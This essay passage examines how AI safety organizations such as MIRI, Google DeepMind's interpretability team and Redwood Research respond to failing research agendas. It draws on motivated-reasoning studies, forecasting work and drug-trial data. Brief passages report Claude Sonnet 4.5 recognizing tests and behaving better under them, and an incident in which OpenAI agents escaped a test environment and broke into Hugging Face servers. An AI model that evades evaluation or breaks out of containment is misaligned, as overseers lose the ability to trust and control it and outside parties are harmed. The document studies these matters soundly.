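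MIRI's leaders were also more flexible than its staff. Many of the people whose skills fitted the old methods left, and the employee who defended the book called the organization "nearly a ship of Theseus", after the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. An organization can keep its identity small while its researchers' identities remain tied to their methods, and it then changes course partly by changing its staff. Some of those who leave may be better off elsewhere, as the commenter decided about the agent foundations team, but the organization loses people who might have warned it about problems with the new plan.

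A broad mission did not supply a fallback either. When MIRI announced the failure in 2020, it listed some possible next steps: housing a variety of research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying the old theories forward in a different form. All of these were kinds of alignment research, and MIRI turned to policy only in 2023. Its identity may have limited the options it considered, as happened at the digital photography company. According to Bourgon, governments had seemed even less likely to act than researchers were to find a solution, until public opinion changed. That is plausible, and MIRI did not intend the list to be complete. Still, MIRI might have been better prepared for the opening in 2023 if it had spent a little on policy work in the meantime.

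A broad description can also exclude more than it seems to. "Digital photography" is a wider field than memory cards, but it still left out USB drives. Very broad missions exclude too little. Almost any project could be said to help the long-term future go well, so a director with that mission can justify keeping a failing agenda as easily as replacing it.

A proper test would record how many organizations described themselves before their results came in. Researchers would measure how long each one took to leave a method after clearly bad results, comparing organizations with similar reserves and job security for their leaders. They would also have to check whether the switches turned out well, since an organization that changes method too readily can abandon something that would have worked.

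### The case for fixed commitments

Some people in AI safety argue that it can be dangerous to change one's mind too easily. A researcher who judges every plan only by its expected consequences can persuade herself that the best way to reduce the risk is to join a company that builds powerful AI, or to help produce more of the chips it runs on. Evidence about consequences is always shifting, so if the salary or the influence is her real motive, she can still present the move, to herself and others, as a response to new evidence. If her community settled on certain rules years earlier, she has something to lose by breaking them, and her colleagues will notice.

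By this argument, an organization loses a useful check if it can justify any change of method by its mission. Suppose a safety group starts out refusing to work on making AI more capable. It later decides that it needs its own advanced models to do relevant safety research, and then that it must sell those models to pay for the research. It could defend each step as a better means to the same mission. A group that identified with its refusal would have had to admit at the first step that its identity was changing.

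Fixed rules don't remove the problem entirely, because people can also rationalize their choice of rules. Members of a group may agree that integrity matters but disagree about whether honesty means never lying or making sure that others understand every important fact, and each can pick the interpretation that suits them. A rule fixed early may also be wrong. If MIRI's founders had bound themselves in 2000 to their original aim, they would have committed the institute to building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible.

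The two arguments conflict less if an organization sets fixed limits but leaves its methods open. A commitment not to speed up the development of dangerous AI rules out some fallbacks, but it doesn't require anyone to continue a failing research program. MIRI kept its 2017 research private partly to avoid speeding up that development, and it could drop the research without giving up that aim. A fixed method gives much less protection, because people can also stick with it for convenience. For example, an interpretability team that keeps its agenda out of loyalty may also be protecting its jobs.

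## How group loyalty affects the reading of evidence

An organization can define itself by its mission and still misjudge its methods, because its members also belong to groups that hold views about those methods. A director affected by identity-protective reasoning continues a failing agenda because she honestly sees less failure in its results than an outsider would.

### How a belief becomes a badge

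In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues consider factual questions that divide American voters by party, such as whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. Over time, people come to treat the answer to such a question as a sign of which side someone is on. A person whose answer differs from her group's then risks losing her friends' trust, and perhaps work as well. Being wrong about the facts does her almost no harm, since one citizen's opinion doesn't change the crime rate. It is therefore in her interest to read the evidence as her group does, and she may do so without being aware of it.

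Few facts become badges. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work against bacterial infections, for example.

Once a belief signals loyalty to a group, people tend to protect it by checking unwelcome findings more closely than welcome ones. Suppose twenty studies bear on an agenda, ten favorable and ten unfavorable, and three in each ten have a flaw that a careful reader would find. A researcher who skims the favorable studies and reads the unfavorable ones closely will throw out three unfavorable studies. She now counts ten studies against seven, or 59 percent in favor, although the evidence was evenly balanced. A colleague who reviewed her three criticisms would find them all correct, because her mistake was not looking for the same flaws in the favorable studies.

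### The handgun experiment

Kahan and colleagues wanted to know whether people who are good with numbers resist this bias. In the spring of 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy and a table of invented results. Some saw results for a skin cream, and others for a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. These data favor the ban, because crime fell in 25 percent of the cities with a ban and in only 16 percent of the others. Many people instead notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that bans increase crime. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer.

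Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, more numerate people did better and politics made no meaningful difference. When it was about handguns, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. The table below shows the estimated advantage, in percentage points, of someone who got seven numeracy questions right over someone who got three.

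| Political group | Right answer suits their politics | Right answer contradicts their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |

Kahan and colleagues found a wider political gap in accuracy among highly numerate people (45 points) than among less numerate ones (25 points). They concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, accepting a quick wrong answer if they like it and working harder if they don't. This would be bad for AI safety, a field full of numerate people, because its best analysts would also be the best at explaining away failure. But the 20-point difference had a margin of error of 16 points, so even the original evidence for this conclusion was not very strong.

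### What survived replication

The claim that numeracy widens the political gap in how people read evidence has mostly not held up. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports that Persson and colleagues found no such general tendency in a 2021 replication with about 3,000 participants. The replication was preregistered, meaning that they committed to their analysis in advance.

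Two of the original researchers had argued that failed replications might come from unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore used a national panel that one of the original researchers accepted as representative. They tested 2,355 people on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

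People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited them. On gun control alone, the political effect was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. That is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference could be due to chance.

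Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically charged numerical information*, also found a political bias that didn't depend on numeracy. But the bias doesn't always appear. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar problems about the pandemic and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any problem.

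The remaining evidence supports a modest bias, about nine percentage points in the most representative test. Roughly one person in eleven misread the table but would have read it correctly if the answer had been welcome. Little evidence remains that cleverness makes the bias worse.

### Different starting beliefs

Some of what looks like loyalty may be ordinary reasoning from different prior beliefs, because a strong belief is a legitimate reason to doubt a study that contradicts it.

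Suppose a researcher is 90 percent confident that an agenda works, and a new study finds that it doesn't. She knows that one in five such studies is flawed, and that a flawed study is equally likely to report either result. A negative result could come from a sound study of an agenda that fails, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or from a flawed study, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. She should therefore put the chance that this study is flawed at 0.10/0.18, or 56 percent. A skeptic who gave the agenda only a 10 percent chance of working would put it at 0.10/0.82, or 12 percent. Both have reasoned correctly, but they disagree sharply about the quality of the same study.

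The optimist's confidence in the agenda should still fall from 90 percent to 50 percent after this study, and to 10 percent after a second, independent study with the same result. If she is still at 90 percent after both, her starting belief can't explain why.

The two explanations are hard to separate in real disputes because people seldom write down their prior beliefs and often got them from their group. Researchers have tried to separate them in the table experiments, with conflicting results. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's prior beliefs about each policy, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points.

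Yu and Opfer tested 1,000 people online and found no motivated numeracy when they sorted them by politics. In an unplanned analysis, they did find it when they sorted people by their earlier opinion on the question, even for the skin cream, a question on which the parties had no positions. Politics only weakly predicted opinions about gun control in their sample, so it was a poor measure of which answer people wanted.

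A board can persuade a director with more good studies if she merely started from a different belief, but if she is protecting her place in a group, she will find something wrong with each one.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

The best-known story about a group that refused to accept bad news is unreliable. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group undercover and described it in their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*. They reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the believers became more committed and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which psychologists later applied to escalation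 of commitment.

Thomas Kelly, a political scientist (not the philosopher of sunk costs), examined the researchers' newly unsealed notes. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), he argues that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted date. One leading member, the doctor Charles Laughead, had sent announcements to magazines, and the group had worked hard to convert visiting teenagers. Afterwards the group dissolved, and Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected saucers to collect her physically. Followers later compiled her teachings in 24 books, none of which defends the prediction.

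The observers also helped produce what they reported. Martin's followers revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation, left the house, then came back and said his doubts were gone. She cheered up and wrote a new message that the group's goodness had saved the world. The members eagerly shared it with the press, and this new enthusiasm for publicity was the book's main evidence that the failure had made them seek converts.

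Kelly's account doesn't show that the believers became good judges of evidence, since Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFO beliefs deepened. Gulyas also thinks the theory of cognitive dissonance can still hold despite the flaws in the original study. But giving up a failed prediction while keeping the worldview behind it is different from doubling down on the prediction. Kelly cites several later studies of other religious groups, including Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed prophecies weakened conviction or recruitment.

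If Kelly is right, three psychologists ignored evidence against their own theory about people who ignore evidence. Readers who expect a safety organization to cling to its agenda could make the same mistake, so they have reason to be cautious about both this story and their own expectations.

### Worried and skeptical forecasters

Nobody seems to have run the table experiment on questions about AI risk. The nearest study is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 participants, some worried about AI risk and others skeptical. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the skeptics were mostly superforecasters. They read, debated and made forecasts, with the skeptics spending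 about 80 hours each on average and the worried participants about 31.

The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved substantially toward the other during the project.

Rosenberg and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement between the skeptics and the worried group to different expectations about the long run and different general outlooks. They found moderate evidence that lack of effort or understanding was not the cause, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics found theoretical arguments about AI risk unpersuasive and wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behavior. The groups were much closer over a longer period, with the skeptics giving a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would do humanity severe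 harm within a thousand years.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

Two forecasters can both learn from the same event and still be far apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worried forecaster puts a risk at 20 percent, thinks the event is as likely as not, and would move to 25 percent if it happened and 15 percent if it didn't. A skeptic puts the risk at 0.12 percent, gives the event a 5 percent chance, and would move to 1.2 percent if it happened. If it does happen, the skeptic's estimate rises tenfold, yet the gap between them widens from about 20 percentage points to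 about 24.

This outcome fits both explanations. People with very different starting beliefs would behave this way, and so would people whose colleagues expect them to stay worried or unworried. It will be possible to separate the two later because the participants recorded conditional forecasts, meaning what they would believe if each event did or didn't happen. If participants don't change their beliefs as they forecast once the questions resolve, that would suggest their colleagues' expectations are influencing them.

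Rosenberg published a journal version in 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*. In Todd's later scoring, superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts had. This counts somewhat against the skeptics, though faster progress than expected does not show that AI will cause a catastrophe.

### Forecasters who changed their minds in public

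In November 2026 two forecasting groups publicly made large revisions to their forecasts. The AI Futures Project moved its date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Nextgov/FCW reported that month, under the headline "'I was seriously wrong'", that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Publishing numbers regularly probably made it easier for Daniel Kokotajlo to change his forecast. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier and that it still planned to revise them regularly. A forecaster who does this every few months can change a date without recanting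 anything, but an institute that has said for years only that its approach is "promising" has no number to lower, so any retreat looks like a reversal.

But the participants in the adversarial collaboration also wrote down their estimates, and they hardly changed them. They were judging an outcome as far off as 2100 and had mostly arguments to go on. The AI Futures forecasters had a new estimate of how fast one company was progressing, which bore directly on a date a year or two away. Publishing numbers makes it easier to respond to evidence like that when it is available.

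Both groups concluded that AI was more urgent than they had thought, and a group famous for a scenario called "AI 2027" loses little standing among its readers by moving its forecasts toward 2027. Moving them later would better test its independence. The AI Futures Project says it updates in both directions, and Kokotajlo's earlier median of late 2029 suggests that he wasn't simply defending the scenario's title. MIRI's recent changes of method also followed from growing pessimism, so none of these examples shows people in AI safety accepting news that their own community would find unwelcome.

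### From voters to safety staff

Participants in the table experiments were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a political question. Staff judging their own agenda differ from these participants in ways that could weaken or strengthen the bias.

Kahan's explanation depends on a voter's opinion having no effect on the outcome, whereas a research director who is wrong may waste years of her team's work. She also has more expertise than someone reading an unfamiliar table, and more time to check her first impression. These differences should weaken the bias.

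A voter who changes her mind about handguns can keep her job and most of her friends. But in a small field, a researcher's friends may also be her colleagues, her reviewers and the people who advise her funder, so she may lose much more socially by reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

It is also unclear which beliefs in AI safety have become signs of group membership. Views on whether to pause AI development seem to have become one, since people sort themselves into camps by them, but views on whether a particular interpretability method scales to larger models probably haven't outside the teams that use it. The nine-point figure therefore can't be used to predict how biased a safety organization will be.

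### Agreeing in advance on what would settle a dispute

The remedy best suited to this mechanism is for an agenda's supporters and critics to agree on a test before anyone knows the result, so nobody can raise the standard of proof after seeing an unwelcome answer.

Suppose an interpretability team says that it can tell from a model's internal workings whether the model has a hidden aim, and a critic thinks the team is guessing. They ask a third party to prepare twenty models, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to plant a hidden aim in it. They agree on three outcomes:

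- If the team gets 16 or more right, the critic concedes. Guessing would do this well only 0.6 percent of the time, while a method that is right 90 percent of the time would do so 96 percent of the time.
- If the team gets 12 or fewer right, the team concedes. Guessing would produce such a score 87 percent of the time, and the 90 percent method almost never would.
- If the score is 13, 14 or 15, neither side concedes and they test another twenty models.

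The team and its critic should also argue out their other disagreements about the test before running it. For example, the critic may object that a planted aim is easier to find than one that arises by itself in training. If she raises this before the test, the team can look for a better design or accept that the test supports a narrower claim. If she raises it only after losing, she may be right, but she will seem to be protecting her side. The team should choose a critic whose own colleagues would be annoyed if she agreed to an easy test.

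Many important disagreements in AI safety have no decisive test. The forecasters spent dozens of hours looking for questions that would be settled by 2030, and one of the best they found was expected to close only a twentieth of the gap between their views. An organization is more likely to find a decisive test for a claim about its own method than for a claim about how hard alignment is.

Some simple habits could help people check favorable and unfavorable evidence equally closely. Reviewers can judge a study's design before they see its result, or spend the same amount of time looking for flaws in favorable and unfavorable studies. Before a test, staff can record how confident they would be in the research agenda if it succeeded and if it failed. A director who said her confidence would fall to 40 percent after a failure, but stays at 80, will at least have to explain why. I know of no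 trial of these habits in an AI safety organization.

Training and clearer charts address errors in reading data, not partisan bias. Numerate people in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues made fewer mistakes, but the political gap was just as large among them. Yu and Opfer showed some people the same data on number lines instead of in a table, and accuracy rose from 43 to 56 percent. The improvement was no greater on the handgun question than on the skin cream question, so the clearer format didn't make people less partisan.

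## How bad results fail to reach the decision

Many bad results never reach the director. A team may track a measure that can't show failure, or judge a finished project against an easier goal than the one it started with. A researcher may also know the agenda is failing and keep quiet.

The best evidence on this from AI safety comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team and Redwood Research, which both changed course and publicly explained why. The decision-makers gave both accounts themselves, so hindsight may have made the warning signs look clearer than they were. Organizations where the bad news never surfaced have published no such accounts.

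### Scores that can't show failure

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model seems to spread each concept over many of them. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple neural network, to convert the activations into a much longer list of "latents", nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the original activations from the nonzero ones. They hoped that each latent would stand for one recognizable concept.

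Training an SAE means minimizing

‖x − x̂‖² + λS

Here x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, S measures how many latents are active, and λ sets the weight on S. The first term gives a reconstruction score and the second a sparsity score. A team can improve both without checking whether the latents are useful for anything.

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team he leads, Nanda (2025) called the scores used to judge SAEs "pretty mediocre metrics" and said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. Nobody expected an SAE to copy the activations perfectly, and nobody could say how large an error was too large. Any improvement on last month's score therefore looked like progress, and no score would have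 given the team a clear reason to stop. This measure was even vaguer than the milestone that kept an unbiased director on a failing agenda in the worked example.

The team also could not check its SAEs against the right answer because, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained in its March 2025 report, nobody has a list of a model's true concepts. They turned instead to the practical task of detecting when a user wants a chatbot to do something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with the hardest problems, SAEs should already make something new possible.

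The team compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The first was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The second did the same with only a few SAE latents. The team trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources.

To make the test hard, the team hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. It also included harmless prompts that looked alarming, such as one that asked only how many words a dangerous request contained. The jailbreaks in the final test differed from those in training. The team expected the SAE detector to handle the unfamiliar prompts better, because a detector that uses a few meaningful concepts is less likely to rely on accidental features of its training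 examples.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts, and the SAE detector did worse. A detector that used a single latent couldn't fit its own training examples. One that used about 20 latents could, and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the SAE's rebuilt activations, which suggests that the SAEs were discarding information the task needed.

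SAEs did help the team find flaws in its own data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. But Smith and colleagues thought they could probably have found the flaws in other ways with more time.

They called the result disheartening but not enough by itself to change course. Other researchers had reported similar disappointments when using SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods matched SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising. The team wrote in a blog post about the research, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that it "really wanted SAEs to win" but that the gains kept disappearing once it looked hard for a strong simple method to compare them with. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also worked on the 2025 paper, so it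 was not fully independent of DeepMind's result.

In March 2025, the DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs. It kept them as a tool but speculated that the field had overinvested in them. It said it might return to the research if somebody made significant progress on SAEs' main flaws, or if it found an especially important and tractable direction.

The team probably wasn't escalating its commitment in early 2024, because the measure it had chosen couldn't produce a clear bad result for it to ignore. Once it ran a test that SAEs could fail, it cut back its SAE work, although its members had invested a great deal in the method and hoped it would succeed.

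### Proxy tasks and their critics

In December 2025, Nanda announced a wider change of direction. His team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but it now works on narrower problems where it can check whether its methods help. One of his examples comes from Anthropic, whose safety tests had found no misaligned behavior in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at noticing tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded how the model's activations differed between prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real conversation. When they subtracted the difference, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. Nanda pointed out that this method was crude and that the field's more ambitious work had not helped.

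He advises researchers to start with their ultimate aim, such as stopping a model from thinking it is in a test, and then find a "proxy task", something they can measure on today's models that tracks progress toward that aim. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make the researchers more confident of reaching the aim. It also advises trying the simplest methods first, since researchers tend to prefer elaborate ones.

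For projects that start from curiosity, the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks. The researchers must then show that what they have learned helps with some objective task, or move on to another approach or problem. They can extend the limit, but the team recommends doing so only once, for a fixed period, and suggests discussing the decision with someone outside the project. Two weeks suits quick experiments on existing models, but the team accepts that slower kinds of research need longer.

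Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that works only when a model states that it is about to lie could get a perfect score on an easy benchmark and miss every serious deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how the proxy task might differ from what they care about.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to this style of reasoning. He thinks people who ask how each project will be useful tend to miss the most important discoveries, which often come from curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. In his view, much of the field has given up on understanding intelligence and settled for small improvements, and newer researchers may not know what the field gave up. He later clarified that he was mainly criticizing other parts of the field and found the DeepMind team's approach more principled.

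Other researchers replied that small improvements account for most progress and could substantially reduce the risk from AI. The team conceded that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on its real aim of making the arrival of advanced AI go well. It also couldn't rule out that the more ambitious work would succeed with more time. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to keep.

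The dispute is about whether deep understanding yields useful results along the way. If it does, several years without many such results are evidence against the ambitious agenda. If the benefits come only at the end, judging agendas by proxy tasks will lead people to abandon good ones too early. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't settle the question, because we don't remember the equally curious people who found nothing.

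Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change, since most people change direction quietly. But he thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety, and he blamed interpretability's long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship". Many readers disagreed with him. A person who doubts many agendas will be right about some of them, so one correct prediction is weak evidence of foresight. Still, Hendrycks had voiced his doubts publicly for years, and the team could not tell from the reconstruction scores whether he was right.

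### When the goal moves

Redwood Research's first large project had a goal specific enough that failure would be clear. In 2021, Redwood began training a system to continue fan fiction without ever describing an injury, with injuries standing in for catastrophes. One model wrote the next sentence, and a second, the classifier, was meant to block it if anyone got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries the classifier would miss, and Redwood trained it on what they found, a method called adversarial training. Redwood wanted a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through.

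In its first report, in May 2022, Redwood instead emphasized that contractors using its best tools needed 13 minutes to find a failure before the adversarial training and 26 minutes afterward. Redwood described this as progress toward techniques that might make deceptive AI substantially less likely. One reader asked whether the project had worked, because he had hoped that finding a failure would become many times harder, and it had become only twice as hard.

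Later that year, Redwood Research published a correction, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, in which the team wrote that it had fallen well short of its target and regretted giving a misleading impression. Adversarial training had not made the classifier's failures on randomly chosen examples any rarer. Using the team's tools, a staff member took about 40 minutes to construct a passage in which a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.1 percent chance of describing an injury.

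The team didn't claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, because its own choices could explain the result. It used small models and updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tools. It also told the contractors to get the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so most of their examples were borderline injuries and the classifier was trained on few obvious ones.

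The optimistic reading had already influenced Redwood's plans. In late 2021, Redwood judged that the project had gone well and divided its researchers between continuing it and starting on interpretability. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (January 2026), a conversation between two of the organization's leaders, Buck Shlegeris and Greenblatt, Shlegeris says he now thinks that judgment was premature.

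Shlegeris blames the tone of the first report on competition for staff. Redwood wanted to be the obvious place for AI safety researchers to work, and the recently founded Anthropic was trying to hire the same people. He says that he and his colleagues felt pressure to look strong and competent, and that they should have tried to attract people who cared about accuracy. The most helpful criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, whose organization was Redwood's main funder. The correction seems to have done Redwood little harm. One reader said it made him hopeful that people in the field could overstate something, admit it and move on.

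After the correction, Redwood still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches. It moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, to get results faster. That work didn't go well either, and everyone on the adversarial training team had left by the time Redwood wrote its 2023 paper on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its developers.

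Redwood lost faith in its interpretability work for a different reason. It had invented causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of how a model does something, and the test could show failure. Researchers replace every internal signal that the explanation treats as irrelevant with the corresponding signal from a different input. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before, so the share of its performance that survives is a score for the explanation. Redwood scored various explanations that researchers had offered over the years and found the scores unimpressive.

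Ryan Greenblatt studied how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He found many minor rules that adjusted one another, with no simple way to write them down. He thinks researchers often pick a behavior that is easy to explain, find one mechanism behind it and never ask how much of the behavior it accounts for. A mechanism that accounts for a tenth of a behavior is a real discovery, but anyone who takes it for the whole explanation will be wrong about the rest.

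In December 2022, during a week's break in an interpretability course that Redwood was running, Shlegeris asked himself whether the work deserved so much effort and became much more doubtful that it did. He and Greenblatt then listed possible uses for the research and usually found an easier route that didn't need human-readable explanations of the model's internals. They now think Redwood should not have done interpretability research at all.

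They also think the wider field has changed its goals without saying so. Greenblatt recalls early talk of translating entire models into code that people could understand, and wonders whether everyone has abandoned the idea. Shlegeris believes interpretability may still be worthwhile for other reasons, but he wants researchers to acknowledge when they have missed one goal and started pursuing another. The DeepMind team acknowledged such a change in December 2025.

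A changed goal may be an improvement, but leaders risk seeing the results compared only with the new one. Redwood's classifier failed to meet its original aim of never missing an injury, but someone who heard only that failures took twice as long to find would have thought it a success. A director who keeps the first project proposal and asks for the final results can compare the two in a few minutes.

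Redwood's changes of course were hard on its staff. It grew to about 20 people in 2022, including many interns and temporary workers, then shrank to four full-time staff by the time of the control paper and later to only Shlegeris and Greenblatt. It had 12 full-time employees when they recorded the podcast. As at MIRI, the organization changed direction partly by changing who worked there. Some people left because they wanted to continue the old work, and others because Shlegeris wasn't confident that they would fit the new work.

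*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published in 2023, reported that about ten people had left Redwood and that its research agenda had changed several times. Another outside observer thought that Redwood had picked an interesting problem but could have realized much sooner that its approach was unlikely to work. The podcast isn't enough to determine whether Redwood was slow, because it records what two leaders remember from several years earlier, and most of the people who might remember it differently have left.

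### Staff who keep quiet

Sometimes a researcher recognizes a bad result and doesn't report it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the "mum effect" in 1970, after finding that people were more willing to pass on good news than bad, even when they were only messengers. Managers have more to lose than messengers do, and a 2007 survey of software project managers by Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace found that status reports were biased about 60 percent of the time, with optimistic bias twice as likely as pessimistic.

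A little reluctance to report bad news adds up when the news passes through several people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a research agenda is failing. A failing agenda always produces a clear bad result, and a sound one never does. The news goes from a researcher to her team leader, then to the research director, then to the board, and each person passes it on plainly 80 percent of the time. The board then hears of a failure only 51 percent of the time. If it hears nothing, there is still a 33 percent chance that the agenda is failing, but a board that trusted its staff to report everything would put the chance at zero.

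Shlegeris and Greenblatt believe something like this happens at Anthropic. They think some employees have reasonable doubts about the company's safety plans but hold back because they don't want to seem to undercut their colleagues or contradict what the company has said. They say others are annoyed by the company's optimism about interpretability but don't talk about it. Greenblatt worries that Anthropic's leaders have made worse decisions because they expected interpretability to solve most safety problems.

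One proposed explanation is that Anthropic's staff care a great deal about safety. This gives the company a strong reason to reassure them, and gives them a strong reason to believe that the plan will work. On this account, safety teams at companies where fewer people care can say openly that their methods are makeshift and unreliable, because the admission upsets few colleagues. If this is right, a strong commitment to a mission can make it harder to report that the mission is going badly.

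This is the opinion of two critics, who don't identify the employees they have in mind and whose organization has competed with Anthropic for staff. They also think OpenAI has similar problems. Anthropic has publicly committed to candor about failure. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement of its approach, it described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and said its role would then be to provide the evidence and sound the alarm. Its researchers also published the unflattering explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test results. But neither fact shows that the critics are wrong, because a company can be open about one model's faults while its staff still hesitate to say that a favored research program won't work.

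Staff may also fear for their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI publicly defended firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three had already posted a letter about their firings to the company's safety oversight groups.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides for the Associated Press. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, but gave no further details.

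Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, an evaluation organization it had brought in to investigate an incident disclosed in July. In that incident, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from his materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

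Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, including security details that could help an attacker, and an employee who leaks them may deserve dismissal whatever their views on safety. But the effect on future reports depends on what the remaining staff believe. If they think Korbak lost his job for speaking too freely to an evaluator, they will be more careful with evaluators, even if OpenAI's account is true. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating in writing what staff may tell an outside evaluator. The dispute concerned incidents and monitoring, so it is only indirect evidence about how staff report a failing research agenda.

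### Publishing failures so that others can stop

When an agenda fails at one organization, others may still be pursuing it. The best evidence on whether they would respond to the failure comes from drug companies. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 drug projects that entered Phase II trials between 1997 and 2014 and recorded what companies did after a rival abandoned a project. He counted two drugs as using the same technology if they acted on the same biological target in the same way.

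| The rival's failed project | Change in the chance that a company ends its own project |
|---|---|
| Same technology, same disease | up 109% |
| Same technology, different disease | up 17% |
| Different technology, same disease | no significant change |

These figures cover about six months after the news. Companies ended about 1.2 percent of projects in an average quarter, so most projects continued even after the most relevant failures. Krieger estimated that without this learning, companies would have run Phase II trials for 1,683 more project-quarters, an increase of 3.7 percent, and that it freed more than $2 billion in spending.

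Two projects that share a technology might fail at about the same time, each because of its own results. Krieger tested for this by looking only at projects too young to have finished their own trials, and found much the same effect. The companies' behavior also hadn't changed before the rival's announcement, which suggests they were responding to the news.

Drug companies have sometimes stopped trials despite the money they had already spent. In 2018 Incyte announced that epacodastat, a cancer drug that blocks the enzyme IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

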